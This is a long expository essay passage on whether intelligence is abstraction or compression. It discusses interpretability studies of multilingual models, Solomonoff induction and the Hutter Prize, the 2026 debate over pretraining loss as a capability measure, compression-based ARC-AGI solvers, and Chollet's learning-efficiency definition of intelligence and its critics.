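Languages provide a test of reuse, because a model could learn "large" once or learn it separately in English, French and Chinese. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in each of these languages. In all three, the same *features*, patterns of activity that respond to a particular idea, became active for smallness and oppositeness. Together they activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

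*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a similar split, with a shared representation in the inner layers and language-specific processing near the end. Changing a few features in the final layers was enough to switch the output language. The choice of language is therefore partly separate from the content. The skull network trained by the standard method lacked this kind of separation.

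Grammar is a harder case because languages express it so differently. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the parts of four models that handle three grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and tested whether the parts used for one language also worked in others. The models reused mechanisms across the fifteen languages tested, but these carried over best between languages of similar types. The mechanisms therefore seem less general than a rule like "the verb agrees with the subject", which is the same for any language that has agreement.

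Such abstractions may form early. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that a model learned general patterns for English verbs before more specific ones, though the paper tested only one model design and one language.

Some attempts to find meaningful structure have failed. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) is a post-mortem on two established methods that were expected to reveal it, one based on which words a model attends to and the other on properties inferred from embeddings. Such failures are stronger evidence against the methods than against the models, because a method that finds nothing may be looking for structure in the wrong terms, as the first linear probes did in Othello. The positive results from interventions are more convincing because changing a feature changed what the model did.

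Sharing a concept between languages is still fairly modest reuse. A model trained on many languages repeatedly meets the same ideas in similar contexts, so we would expect it to store them together. Recognising the inverse square law in both gravity and sound requires applying an idea where nothing in the wording suggests it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closer to what Krakauer and colleagues asked for. It found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If changing one of these representations altered the model's answers about both gravity and sound, that would be direct evidence that the model uses a single internal concept for both.

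## Compression as a measure of intelligence

Examining a network one concept at a time is slow. If good abstractions shorten descriptions, it might be quicker to give a system data it has never seen and count the bits it needs to record them. This idea is the basis for a formal definition of intelligence, a cash prize and, since November 2026, a proposed measure for the AI industry.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

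A good code gives shorter codewords to more likely symbols. The ideal codeword for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. If a predictor gives the next three symbols of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. A better predictor that gave each symbol a probability of 1/2 would reduce the total to 3 bits.

*Arithmetic coding* comes very close to this ideal. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the first symbol, with probability 1/2, gets the upper half. The encoder keeps that half and divides it again. If the second symbol gets the lowest quarter of that half and the third gets the top eighth of that quarter, the result is the interval from 39/64 to 40/64. Every number in this interval starts with the binary digits 0.100111,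 so those six digits record the three symbols. The decoder runs the same predictor, so it can divide the interval in the same way and recover the message. The overhead is at most about two bits, however long the message is.

Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding "u" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding "z" makes it 5 bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns "u" 16 times the probability of "z".

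Language models already produce the probabilities that arithmetic coding needs. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers score these models. For example, they give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in a text is the model's *loss*, or log-perplexity. Dividing the loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits per token, which is about how much space each token takes up on average after arithmetic coding. Training a model to lower its loss therefore trains it to compress text into a smaller file.

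### From ideal prediction to universal intelligence

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out what an ideal predictor would do. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and |p| is a program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is b is then M(xb)/M(x). Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 010101 followed by nothing but 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor expects a 0 next with a probability of 99.9%. If a 1 comes instead, the shorter program drops out and the longer one takes over.

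If a sequence of 0s and 1s comes from a process that takes K bits to describe, the expected squared errors of *Solomonoff induction* add up to at most about 0.35K, even if the sequence never ends. For a 100-bit process, the total is at most 35. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that short descriptions make good predictions. But no computer can carry out the procedure, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print the data.

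Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extended the idea from predicting to acting. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ that give a limited total reward, V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments get much more weight than complex ones. One that takes 10 bits to describe has as much weight as 1,024 that take 20 bits each.

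Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because K is uncomputable and there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) approximated it by testing agents on randomly chosen short programs. The score also depends on the computer that defines K, which is a more serious problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective" after proving that for any computable agent, some choice of computer brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

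Even in this theory, compression is only part of intelligence. The highest-scoring agent, which Hutter named AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions, then searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. Compression raises an agent's score only to the extent that it helps the agent reach its goals.

### The Hutter Prize and language models

Hutter set up a prize in 2006 for compressing 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. He reasoned that a program must understand a text to predict it well. In 2020 he raised the prize fund to €500,000 and the text to a billion bytes. An entry's size includes the program that unpacks it, so competitors can't shrink an entry by moving data into the program. This total is the description length of the text, with the program as the hypothesis. The program must also finish in about two days on a single processor core.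 In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of the original.

Large language models can compress the same text much further if their own size doesn't count. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that had learned mainly from text. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

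| Data | Chinchilla | Standard program |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 8.3% | 32.3% (gzip) |
| Patches of photographs | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

The results for images and speech are the most surprising, because PNG and FLAC are designed for those kinds of data, while Chinchilla had to learn the patterns from earlier data in the same short stretch. This is a form of reuse, since a method the model learned on text also worked on pixels and sound.

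Chinchilla would still lose the Hutter Prize by a wide margin. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 billion bytes, so the compressed Wikipedia text and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original text. Transformers with only a few million parameters compress better than gzip even when their own size is included. For a fixed amount of data, enlarging the model beyond a certain size adds more bits than it saves.

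Like a library of programs, Chinchilla makes up for its own size only if it compresses enough text. It saves 24% of a text's original size compared with gzip, so it breaks even after about 580 billion bytes. Counting every parameter may also be too strict, because a sender and a receiver could each train an identical network as the text arrives, and would then need to share only the short training program. Compression would be poor at the start, when the network had learned little.

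Language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen. Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. Shani and colleagues found no clear relation between compression and scores on a test of knowledge, but they measured how compactly a model grouped words, not how well it predicted text.

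A correlation this strong makes loss a useful predictor of ability, but it doesn't show that compression produces the ability. Models trained with more computing power and better data tend to improve at both. Most of the comparison also predates the wide use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, which has since weakened the correlation between the two measures.

### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

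Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the strongest recent case for compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he says that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposed that AI companies use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures for its *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

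Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, from February 2026. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to a probability of about 47%. If both models divide the code into the same tokens, the compressed code would be about 16% shorter with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-4o.

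According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), loss is improving an estimated four to ten times faster than before, depending on how one fits the trend, but two indexes that combine many benchmarks show no matching break. Intelligence therefore hasn't obviously sped up by the same factor. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem. Improving at this raises benchmark scores but hardly affects the base model's loss.

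The sudden fall in loss may also have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The earlier figures fit this reading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

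Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

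| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Ranking these models by loss would place GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Developers can also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how quickly the network's weights adjust near the end of training.

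Pachocki could reconcile the table with his view by saying that reinforcement learning taught o3 to make better use of what its base model already contained. But that would mean the ability to use knowledge makes a large difference by itself, and loss doesn't measure that ability. Or o3 may have learned new abstractions of action, such as checking a result before relying on it or splitting a problem into cases. These would be compressed descriptions of how to solve problems, and a test of how well the base model predicts code would not detect them. The table is therefore stronger evidence against loss as a measure of intelligence than against the view that intelligence is abstraction.

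Loss also depends heavily on how well the training data match the test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. They had to compare the models by benchmark scores because a model's loss on any fixed text partly reflects how similar its training data were to that text. A company that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on code even if its model is no better at anything else.

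It is also unclear how much of a gain in intelligence a given drop in loss represents. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but isn't proportional to it, so halving someone's reaction time wouldn't make them twice as intelligent.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Two recent programs use compression to solve problems directly. Both work on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles that HRM and TRM also attempted.

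Liao and Gu (2025) described the first, CompressARC, in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. It starts with a small network of random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network turns a short list of numbers, z, into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts z and the network to reduce

(bits needed to state z) + (bits needed to correct the known grids)

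The missing grid has no known colours to correct, so it adds nothing to the total. The network fills it with what its description of the other grids implies. If every example turns red squares blue, for instance, stating that rule once is shorter than listing each grid's colours separately, and a network that has found the shorter description will also turn red squares blue in the answer.

The sum only approximates a true description length. Eight ten-by-ten grids in ten colours take about 2,700 bits to write out, while CompressARC has 76,000 parameters, so its weights would take more bits than the puzzle even at one bit each. Liao and Gu use a standard training objective, with a penalty on the network, instead of searching through short programs. They also build in symmetries so that the network treats a puzzle and its mirror image alike.

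Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle, without using a neural network. It evolves a population of candidate programs by varying them and selecting the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. People can read the resulting programs, and AlexNot keeps a range of plausible answers as well as the best one.

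| | CompressARC | AlexNot |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 20% on the evaluation puzzles | – |
| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | 4% | 13.3% on the public puzzles |
| Work per puzzle | About 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card | 30 seconds of processor time, or $0.000035 |

The winner of the 2025 competition, NVARC, learned from large amounts of artificial data. It cost $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025*, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24% on the private puzzles in 2025, so AlexNot probably solved some puzzles that NVARC could not, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

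Both programs have clear limits. CompressARC can fill in gaps, crop an image and connect dots, but Liao and Gu report that it can't count, repeat an operation many times or simulate a moving agent. AlexNot's 13.3% is 16 of 120 public puzzles, so comparing it with scores on private puzzles may make it look better than it is. Its search also depends on pattern-matchers that people wrote, and their choice of basic terms had already solved part of the problem, as in Korf's work on the Eight Puzzle.

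These results are good evidence that minimising description length can find a rule from a handful of examples, with no earlier training in CompressARC's case. They provide less support for the other half of the abstraction view, which is about reuse. CompressARC discards its network after each puzzle, so nothing it learns about symmetry from one puzzle carries over to the next. The AlexNot paper treats compression as only one of three equal principles, alongside search and pattern-matching, and one of its headings is "Compression Is Not All You Need".

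### The dispute over whether compression is intelligence

Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, was attracted to the idea of compression early on. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he named among his teenage influences a book that portrays the mind as a hierarchy of modules for prediction or compression. But when the conversation turned to the Hutter Prize, he argued that compression is a tool of intelligence and not intelligence itself. His reason was that a compressor only has to describe the data it has, while a mind has to act in a future that will differ from the past and can't know in advance which details it will need.

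The code that best compresses past data can do worse than no compression if the data changes. Suppose four symbols have occurred with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code gives them codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which averages 1.75 bits per symbol. If the frequencies then change to 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the same code averages 2.63 bits per symbol, more than the 2 bits needed without compression.

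Defenders of compression can reasonably reply to this example that a better compressor adapts. Solomonoff's predictor never discards a program that still fits the data, so when the pattern changes it has an alternative ready, such as the 30-bit program in the earlier example. The Hutter Prize also requires lossless compression, so an entry can't leave out any detail that might matter later. But no real mind can store every detail or consider every program, so people have to guess what they can safely forget. Chollet's objection is therefore strongest for limited minds, for which abstraction matters most.

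A model can also have a low loss but lack an important concept, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer there from 1/1,024 to 1/2, which saves 9 bits per 10,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 1.1 bits per token, so this large gain in reasoning would reduce it by less than 0.1%, and a slight improvement in predicting punctuation could reduce it more.

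In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to illustrate how predicting text can require understanding it. When the detective is about to reveal the murderer's name, a model has to understand the plot to predict the next word. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, hard cases like this are among the few places where it can still improve. This may be why small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in ability. But nobody can use this explanation to work out which ability a given reduction will bring. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

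The shortest code for some data may also use the wrong concepts for other problems, as the ellipses did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. A defender of compression can reply that if the data included tides, falling stones and comets as well as orbits, stating the law of gravitation once would take fewer bits than describing each kind of motion separately. This reply is convincing, and it matches what DreamCoder did with its physics formulas. But it implies that a compression score measures intelligence only relative to a collection of data, so someone has to choose a collection varied enough that general concepts shorten the code.

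Human performance is the most awkward case for measuring intelligence by text compression. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3. By that standard, a program that could barely do arithmetic was more intelligent than people. The obvious defence of the measure is that the program had read hundreds of billions of words, and a person reads at most a tiny fraction of that. A fair comparison would have to allow for experience, as Chollet's definition does.

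## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet made this allowance for experience part of his definition. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks go beyond that experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* sums this up as how quickly a system can learn new skills, where "quickly" refers to how much information the system needs rather than how much time.

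### Why skill is not enough

In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for the field, because playing it seemed to require perception, reasoning and study. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but according to Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the win taught researchers little about human intelligence. Building a machine that could only play chess had turned out to be easier than building one with the general abilities people use to play it.

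Chollet argues that the same can happen with any task that developers know in advance, because they can "buy" skill with more data or more hand-written knowledge. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, that the only intelligence behind a conventional program is the programmer's. The programmer has anticipated every case, so the program never has to handle anything new. In the 2024 talk transcribed by Metacast, he compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, which can extend the network beyond the places someone chose beforehand.

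Skill is still evidence of intelligence, since somebody must have built the roads. But the builders may have been the developers and not the system. To find out, a tester needs problems that neither of them expected. Chollet grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they were prepared for:

| Level of generalization | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that someone has specified exactly | A lookup table |
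| Local | New cases of a familiar kind | A network that recognises new photos of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one broad area | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | New kinds of situation, with little or no data about them | People |

A network with only local generalization may label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard if its training pictures included no sofas. The textbook gives landing a rocket on the moon as an example of extreme generalization. A network might need tens of thousands to millions of trial launches, but people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. This comparison leaves out the centuries of observation behind the physics, which a fair count of experience would include.

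### Core knowledge

Chollet's paper divides what people are born with into reflexes, strategies for learning, and knowledge about the world. Reflexes belong to a particular body and don't matter for AI. Strategies for learning are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. Of the three, a fair comparison has to account only for knowledge, which he calls *priors*.

To compare AI systems with people, Chollet proposes tests that require only *core knowledge*, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for ideas that people have at birth or acquire very early. The four kinds he uses are about objects, agents that pursue goals, numbers, and basic geometry. The ARC-AGI puzzles therefore consist of coloured grids without words. ARC Prize points out that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems that hadn't trained on large amounts of text.

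Even when a test's puzzles require only core knowledge, test-takers can bring other relevant experience. An adult has had decades of practice with pictures and diagrams. A model may have trained on many similar puzzles, and such training helped the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### The formula

Chollet turned the definition into a formula. With slightly simplified notation, it is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω θ Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

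The terms are:

- *Scope*: the set of tasks that the average covers.
- *Task value*, ω: how much weight the person making the comparison gives to a task.
- *Skill threshold*, θ: the level of skill that the system has to reach.
- *Curriculum*, C: the series of situations and feedback from which the system learns a task. The sum runs over all curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each. A curriculum that leaves it below the threshold adds nothing.
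- *Generalization difficulty*, GD: how much of the solution goes beyond what the training situations called for.
- *Priors*, P: how much of the solution the system already had at the start.
- *Experience*, E: how much new and relevant information it received while learning.

The last three are fractions of the length of the solution, which is the shortest program S that reaches the threshold. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If someone who had the system's initial state could state S in only 400 more bits, the system started with 600 of the 1,000 bits, so P is 0.6. Experience works the same way, and a repeated example adds nothing once the system has learned from it. Generalization difficulty is

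GD = K(S | S_train) / K(S)

where S_train is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and K(S | S_train) is the number of bits needed to get from it to S. If 500 bits are still missing, GD is 0.5.

Here is a comparison with invented numbers. Two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and experience of 0.3. The first starts with priors of 0.6 and the second with priors of 0.2:

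0.5 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.56

0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

The second system gets nearly twice the score because it reached the same level with less help. The gap would be even larger with the version of GD in Chollet's final formula, which also subtracts what the system knew at the start. The first system began with 0.6 of the solution, so its GD could be at most 0.4 and its score at most 0.44.

Memorising scores close to zero, because generalisation difficulty (GD) is about 0 when the training solution also works in the test. A learner that always chooses S_train, the shortest program that fits its training, scores almost as low. If S_train passes the test, GD is close to 0, and if it fails, the learner misses the threshold. This agrees with Chollet's view that compressing the past is different from preparing for the future. But the formula seems too strict, because finding a short rule behind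 a few examples can be very hard, and most people would call it intelligent.

Which system is more efficient can also depend on the threshold chosen. One system may need less experience than another to get 80% of cases right but far more to get 99% right.

The formula has no term for computing time or energy, so it would give OpenAI's o3 model the same score whatever its computing cost. Chollet uses a broader notion of efficiency in his textbook, where he says that intelligence means getting results with as few resources as possible and objects that o3 used over $20,000 of computing per puzzle in its most expensive test.

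### The kaleidoscope hypothesis

Abstraction doesn't appear in the formula either, so a system could in principle score well without it. Chollet bases his view that abstraction is what produces a high score on a claim about the world, which he calls the *kaleidoscope hypothesis*. A kaleidoscope uses mirrors to make an endless variety of patterns from a few pieces of coloured glass. Chollet thinks the world's variety likewise comes from a fairly small number of elements that recur in different combinations.

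If so, a mind can prepare for situations it has never met. It has to extract the recurring elements from its experience, then select and recombine them when something new comes up. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of someone from the 17th century seeing a jet plane and describing it as a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. The description combines familiar elements in a new way.

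The hypothesis is plausible, but "fairly small" is vague. Chess masters are thought to know about 50,000 chunks for chess alone. Resemblances can also mislead. The textbook mentions that teachers explain electricity as water in a pipe, but water pours out of a cut pipe, while cutting a wire stops the current. A learner therefore has to notice an analogy and also know where it ends, and recurring elements don't make it easier to know where it ends. Choosing among stored macros posed a similar problem.

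In his talk, Chollet also ranked degrees of abstraction, using addition as an example. The lowest is a collection of memorised sums. The second is organised knowledge, which gives roughly correct answers for numbers similar to familiar ones. The third is an exact procedure that can add any two numbers. The fourth, which he identifies with intelligence, is the ability to come up with such procedures for new problems.

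This ranking separates Chollet's view from the simpler idea that a system is intelligent if it contains good abstractions. A pocket calculator has an exact procedure for addition, but it isn't intelligent by Chollet's standard or by that of Krakauer and colleagues.

### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet distinguishes two ways of forming abstractions. *Value-centric* abstraction groups things by how similar they are on a continuous scale. Suppose you find beetles 10, 11 and 12 millimetres long, and others of 30, 31 and 32. You could summarise them as two types with typical lengths of 11 and 31 millimetres, and assign a new beetle of 13 millimetres to the first type. With more features, such as colour and shape, the same method can recognise faces or handwriting.

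*Program-centric* abstraction relies on an exact match in structure. One program might add tax to every price in a list and then total the results, while another subtracts a penalty from every score and does the same. Both programs change every item and then add everything up, though the numbers may have nothing in common. A programmer can write that pattern once and leave a gap for the particular change, as DreamCoder did when it learned *map*. Two examples can be enough to reveal the pattern, whereas grouping by similarity usually takes many.

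Each kind suits different problems. A sorting program takes a few lines of code and works on a list of any length. A network trained to sort five numbers needs a lot of data, still makes mistakes, and has to be retrained for ten numbers. But according to the textbook, a programmer who tried to recognise handwritten digits without machine learning might write thousands of lines of code and get 90% right, while a trained network would do much better with less work.

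The textbook, which covers events up to 2025, says that deep learning has almost no ability to form program-centric abstractions. This is too strong, since Lake and Baroni's MLC network learned to combine new words for operations. But MLC failed on alternating functions, which supports the weaker claim that networks learn such structure less reliably than they learn similarities. Chollet describes program-centric and similarity-based abstraction as ends of a spectrum.

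He proposes to combine them. Trying every possible program quickly becomes hopeless, but a network can narrow the search by roughly estimating which programs are promising, and exact checking can then find the right one. Chess players do something similar when they calculate only the few moves that intuition suggests. In his talk, Chollet compared this to planning a trip on a metro map. Drawing a straight line between two stations shows which metro lines to look at first, though it doesn't give the route.

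The other part of the proposal is a library that all AI systems share. When a system detects that it is writing similar code for several tasks, it would write a general version and store it in the library for other systems to use. Some entries would be ordinary code and others trained networks. In Chollet's vision, AI systems would then need to solve each problem only once.

DreamCoder is good evidence that this can work on a small scale. The evidence for a universal library is much weaker, because LEGO-Prover rarely reused its lemmas and later agents often overlooked relevant skills. A solution to one problem helps other systems only if they can recognise that problem when it comes up again.

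### Can anyone calculate the score?

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) finds Chollet's formal definition unconvincing. Its measures of generalization difficulty, priors and experience all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, or even estimate to within a fixed number of bits, for every input.

The result also depends on the programming language. Gurevich considers a task where K(S | S_train) is 1 bit and K(S) is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In another language, every description might be a million bits longer. GD would then be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so one of the easiest possible tasks would become one of the hardest.

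This is a serious problem for the score as an absolute number, but less so for comparisons. In the earlier example with a 1,000-bit solution, GD, P and E are all fractions of the same length, which cancels out, leaving scores of 500/900 and 500/500. Adding a million bits to every description raises the missing 500 bits in each numerator to 1,000,500, but the denominators stay the same because they are differences between lengths. The scores become about 1,112 and 2,001, so the second is still 1.8 times the first. Real languages lengthen some descriptions more than others, though, so changing the language could also change the ranking.

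Gurevich considers using one carefully chosen language, which would remove the ambiguity but leave the quantities uncomputable. He doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on the mathematics, which he sees as a source of inspiration. In practice, Chollet recommends giving systems the same information and comparing how they do on tasks that differ enough from it. This avoids calculating P and E, but the tester still has to judge whether the information is the same and whether the tasks are different enough.

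### Whose tasks count?

ARC Prize chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, reasoning that the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. Such a test is good at finding what AI systems lack, but it can't show whether they are better than people at learning something else, because the selection rule excludes such tasks.

A different scope would produce a different ranking. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) cites an experiment in which pigeons learned, after 15 to 30 days of training, to recognise breast cancer in tissue images with up to 95% accuracy. If the scope were sorting images by texture, pigeons might score very well, though they would be hopeless at most other things people can learn.

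AI systems may have even less familiar strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing AI on a single line of progress. They expect it to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. An average score across tasks hides these patterns, and the choice of tasks can raise or lower it.

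*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the related concern that Chollet's definition may be so closely tied to abstract puzzles that it measures only a talent for them. It also raises the concern that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them. The paper credits Chollet's definition with being hard to satisfy by collecting more training data, because it compares how much data a system and an ordinary person need, rather than their best performance.

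Chollet can answer much of this by pointing out that his formula explicitly includes the scope. He is trying to measure a human-like form of intelligence, and doesn't claim to rank every possible mind. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence depends on an equally arbitrary choice of computer. The concern about puzzles is harder to answer, because it applies even to people. A test that samples only coloured grids needs separate evidence that it predicts how well someone learns a language or a trade.

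### Reach and stored knowledge

A fast learner with a narrow range can score higher on the formula than a slow learner that can do far more. Suppose a scope has 100 tasks, each with a value and threshold of 1. One system masters ten tasks with a ratio of 2 on each and fails the rest, for an average of 0.2. Another masters all 100 with a ratio of 0.15, so its average is 0.15. The first counts as more intelligent, though most people would rather have the second.

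Ng avoids this by separating how well a system performs from how efficiently it learned. He defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce new ones that nobody can tell apart from the originals. Efficiency matters only so far as it helps a system do this for more concepts or adapt when the concepts change. A language model with fixed weights would count as intelligent wherever its answers were good, even if it could no longer learn, though MLC showed that fixed weights don't always prevent learning. The drawback is that a program with enough memorised answers would also count, which Chollet wanted to rule out.

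Because priors count against the learner under Chollet's definition, an expert can also, oddly, score lower than a novice. Suppose an experienced doctor and a student both learn to diagnose a new disease, a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The doctor already knows 0.7 of what the diagnosis requires and needs only 0.1 from new cases. The student starts with 0.1 and needs 0.6.

| | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
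|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Student | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

The student scores higher and may be the better learner. But the doctor needs only a sixth as much new information, which matters more to the first patients. Knowledge can be worth having however much training it took to acquire, especially in AI, where developers pay to train a model once and can then copy it cheaply.

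Chollet's shared library would have the same problem. Every useful function in it would add to a system's priors, so the library could make AI systems much better at new tasks while lowering their intelligence scores.

Chollet accepts that stored knowledge is useful. He calls it automation, and says it has changed what every industry can do. But he values efficient learning more, for a reason that comes from evolution. Fixed behaviour is enough for an animal whose surroundings are predictable, and in his view brains became intelligent because more complex animals kept meeting situations that evolution hadn't prepared them for. By this reasoning, the value of learning efficiently depends on how often the world changes in ways that existing knowledge doesn't cover. A company that processes the same forms every year may need very little of this ability, while a scientist needs a great deal.

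### One measure or many requirements?

Gurevich accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. He asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who replied that Chollet has a model of something, but it is unclear what real phenomenon it describes.

One possible reply draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the new concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one that was more useful to them. By this standard, Chollet's definition can leave out part of what people mean by intelligence and still be an improvement, provided it leads to better predictions or tests. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026)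 applies Carnap's method to six definitions, including learning efficiency. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions, which would give credit for using knowledge as well as for acquiring it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* lists 23 properties that any general intelligence would need, and argues that they belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another. This argument adapts Fodor's work on the sciences. Money, for instance, can be coins, paper or database entries, so no law of physics corresponds to a law about money. The list includes symbol grounding, which means connecting words to the things they stand for. To be listed, a property needs support from at least two independent traditions, such as AI research and law. The paper rejects the search for a single key ingredient and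 concludes that no single advance in AI design can produce general intelligence.

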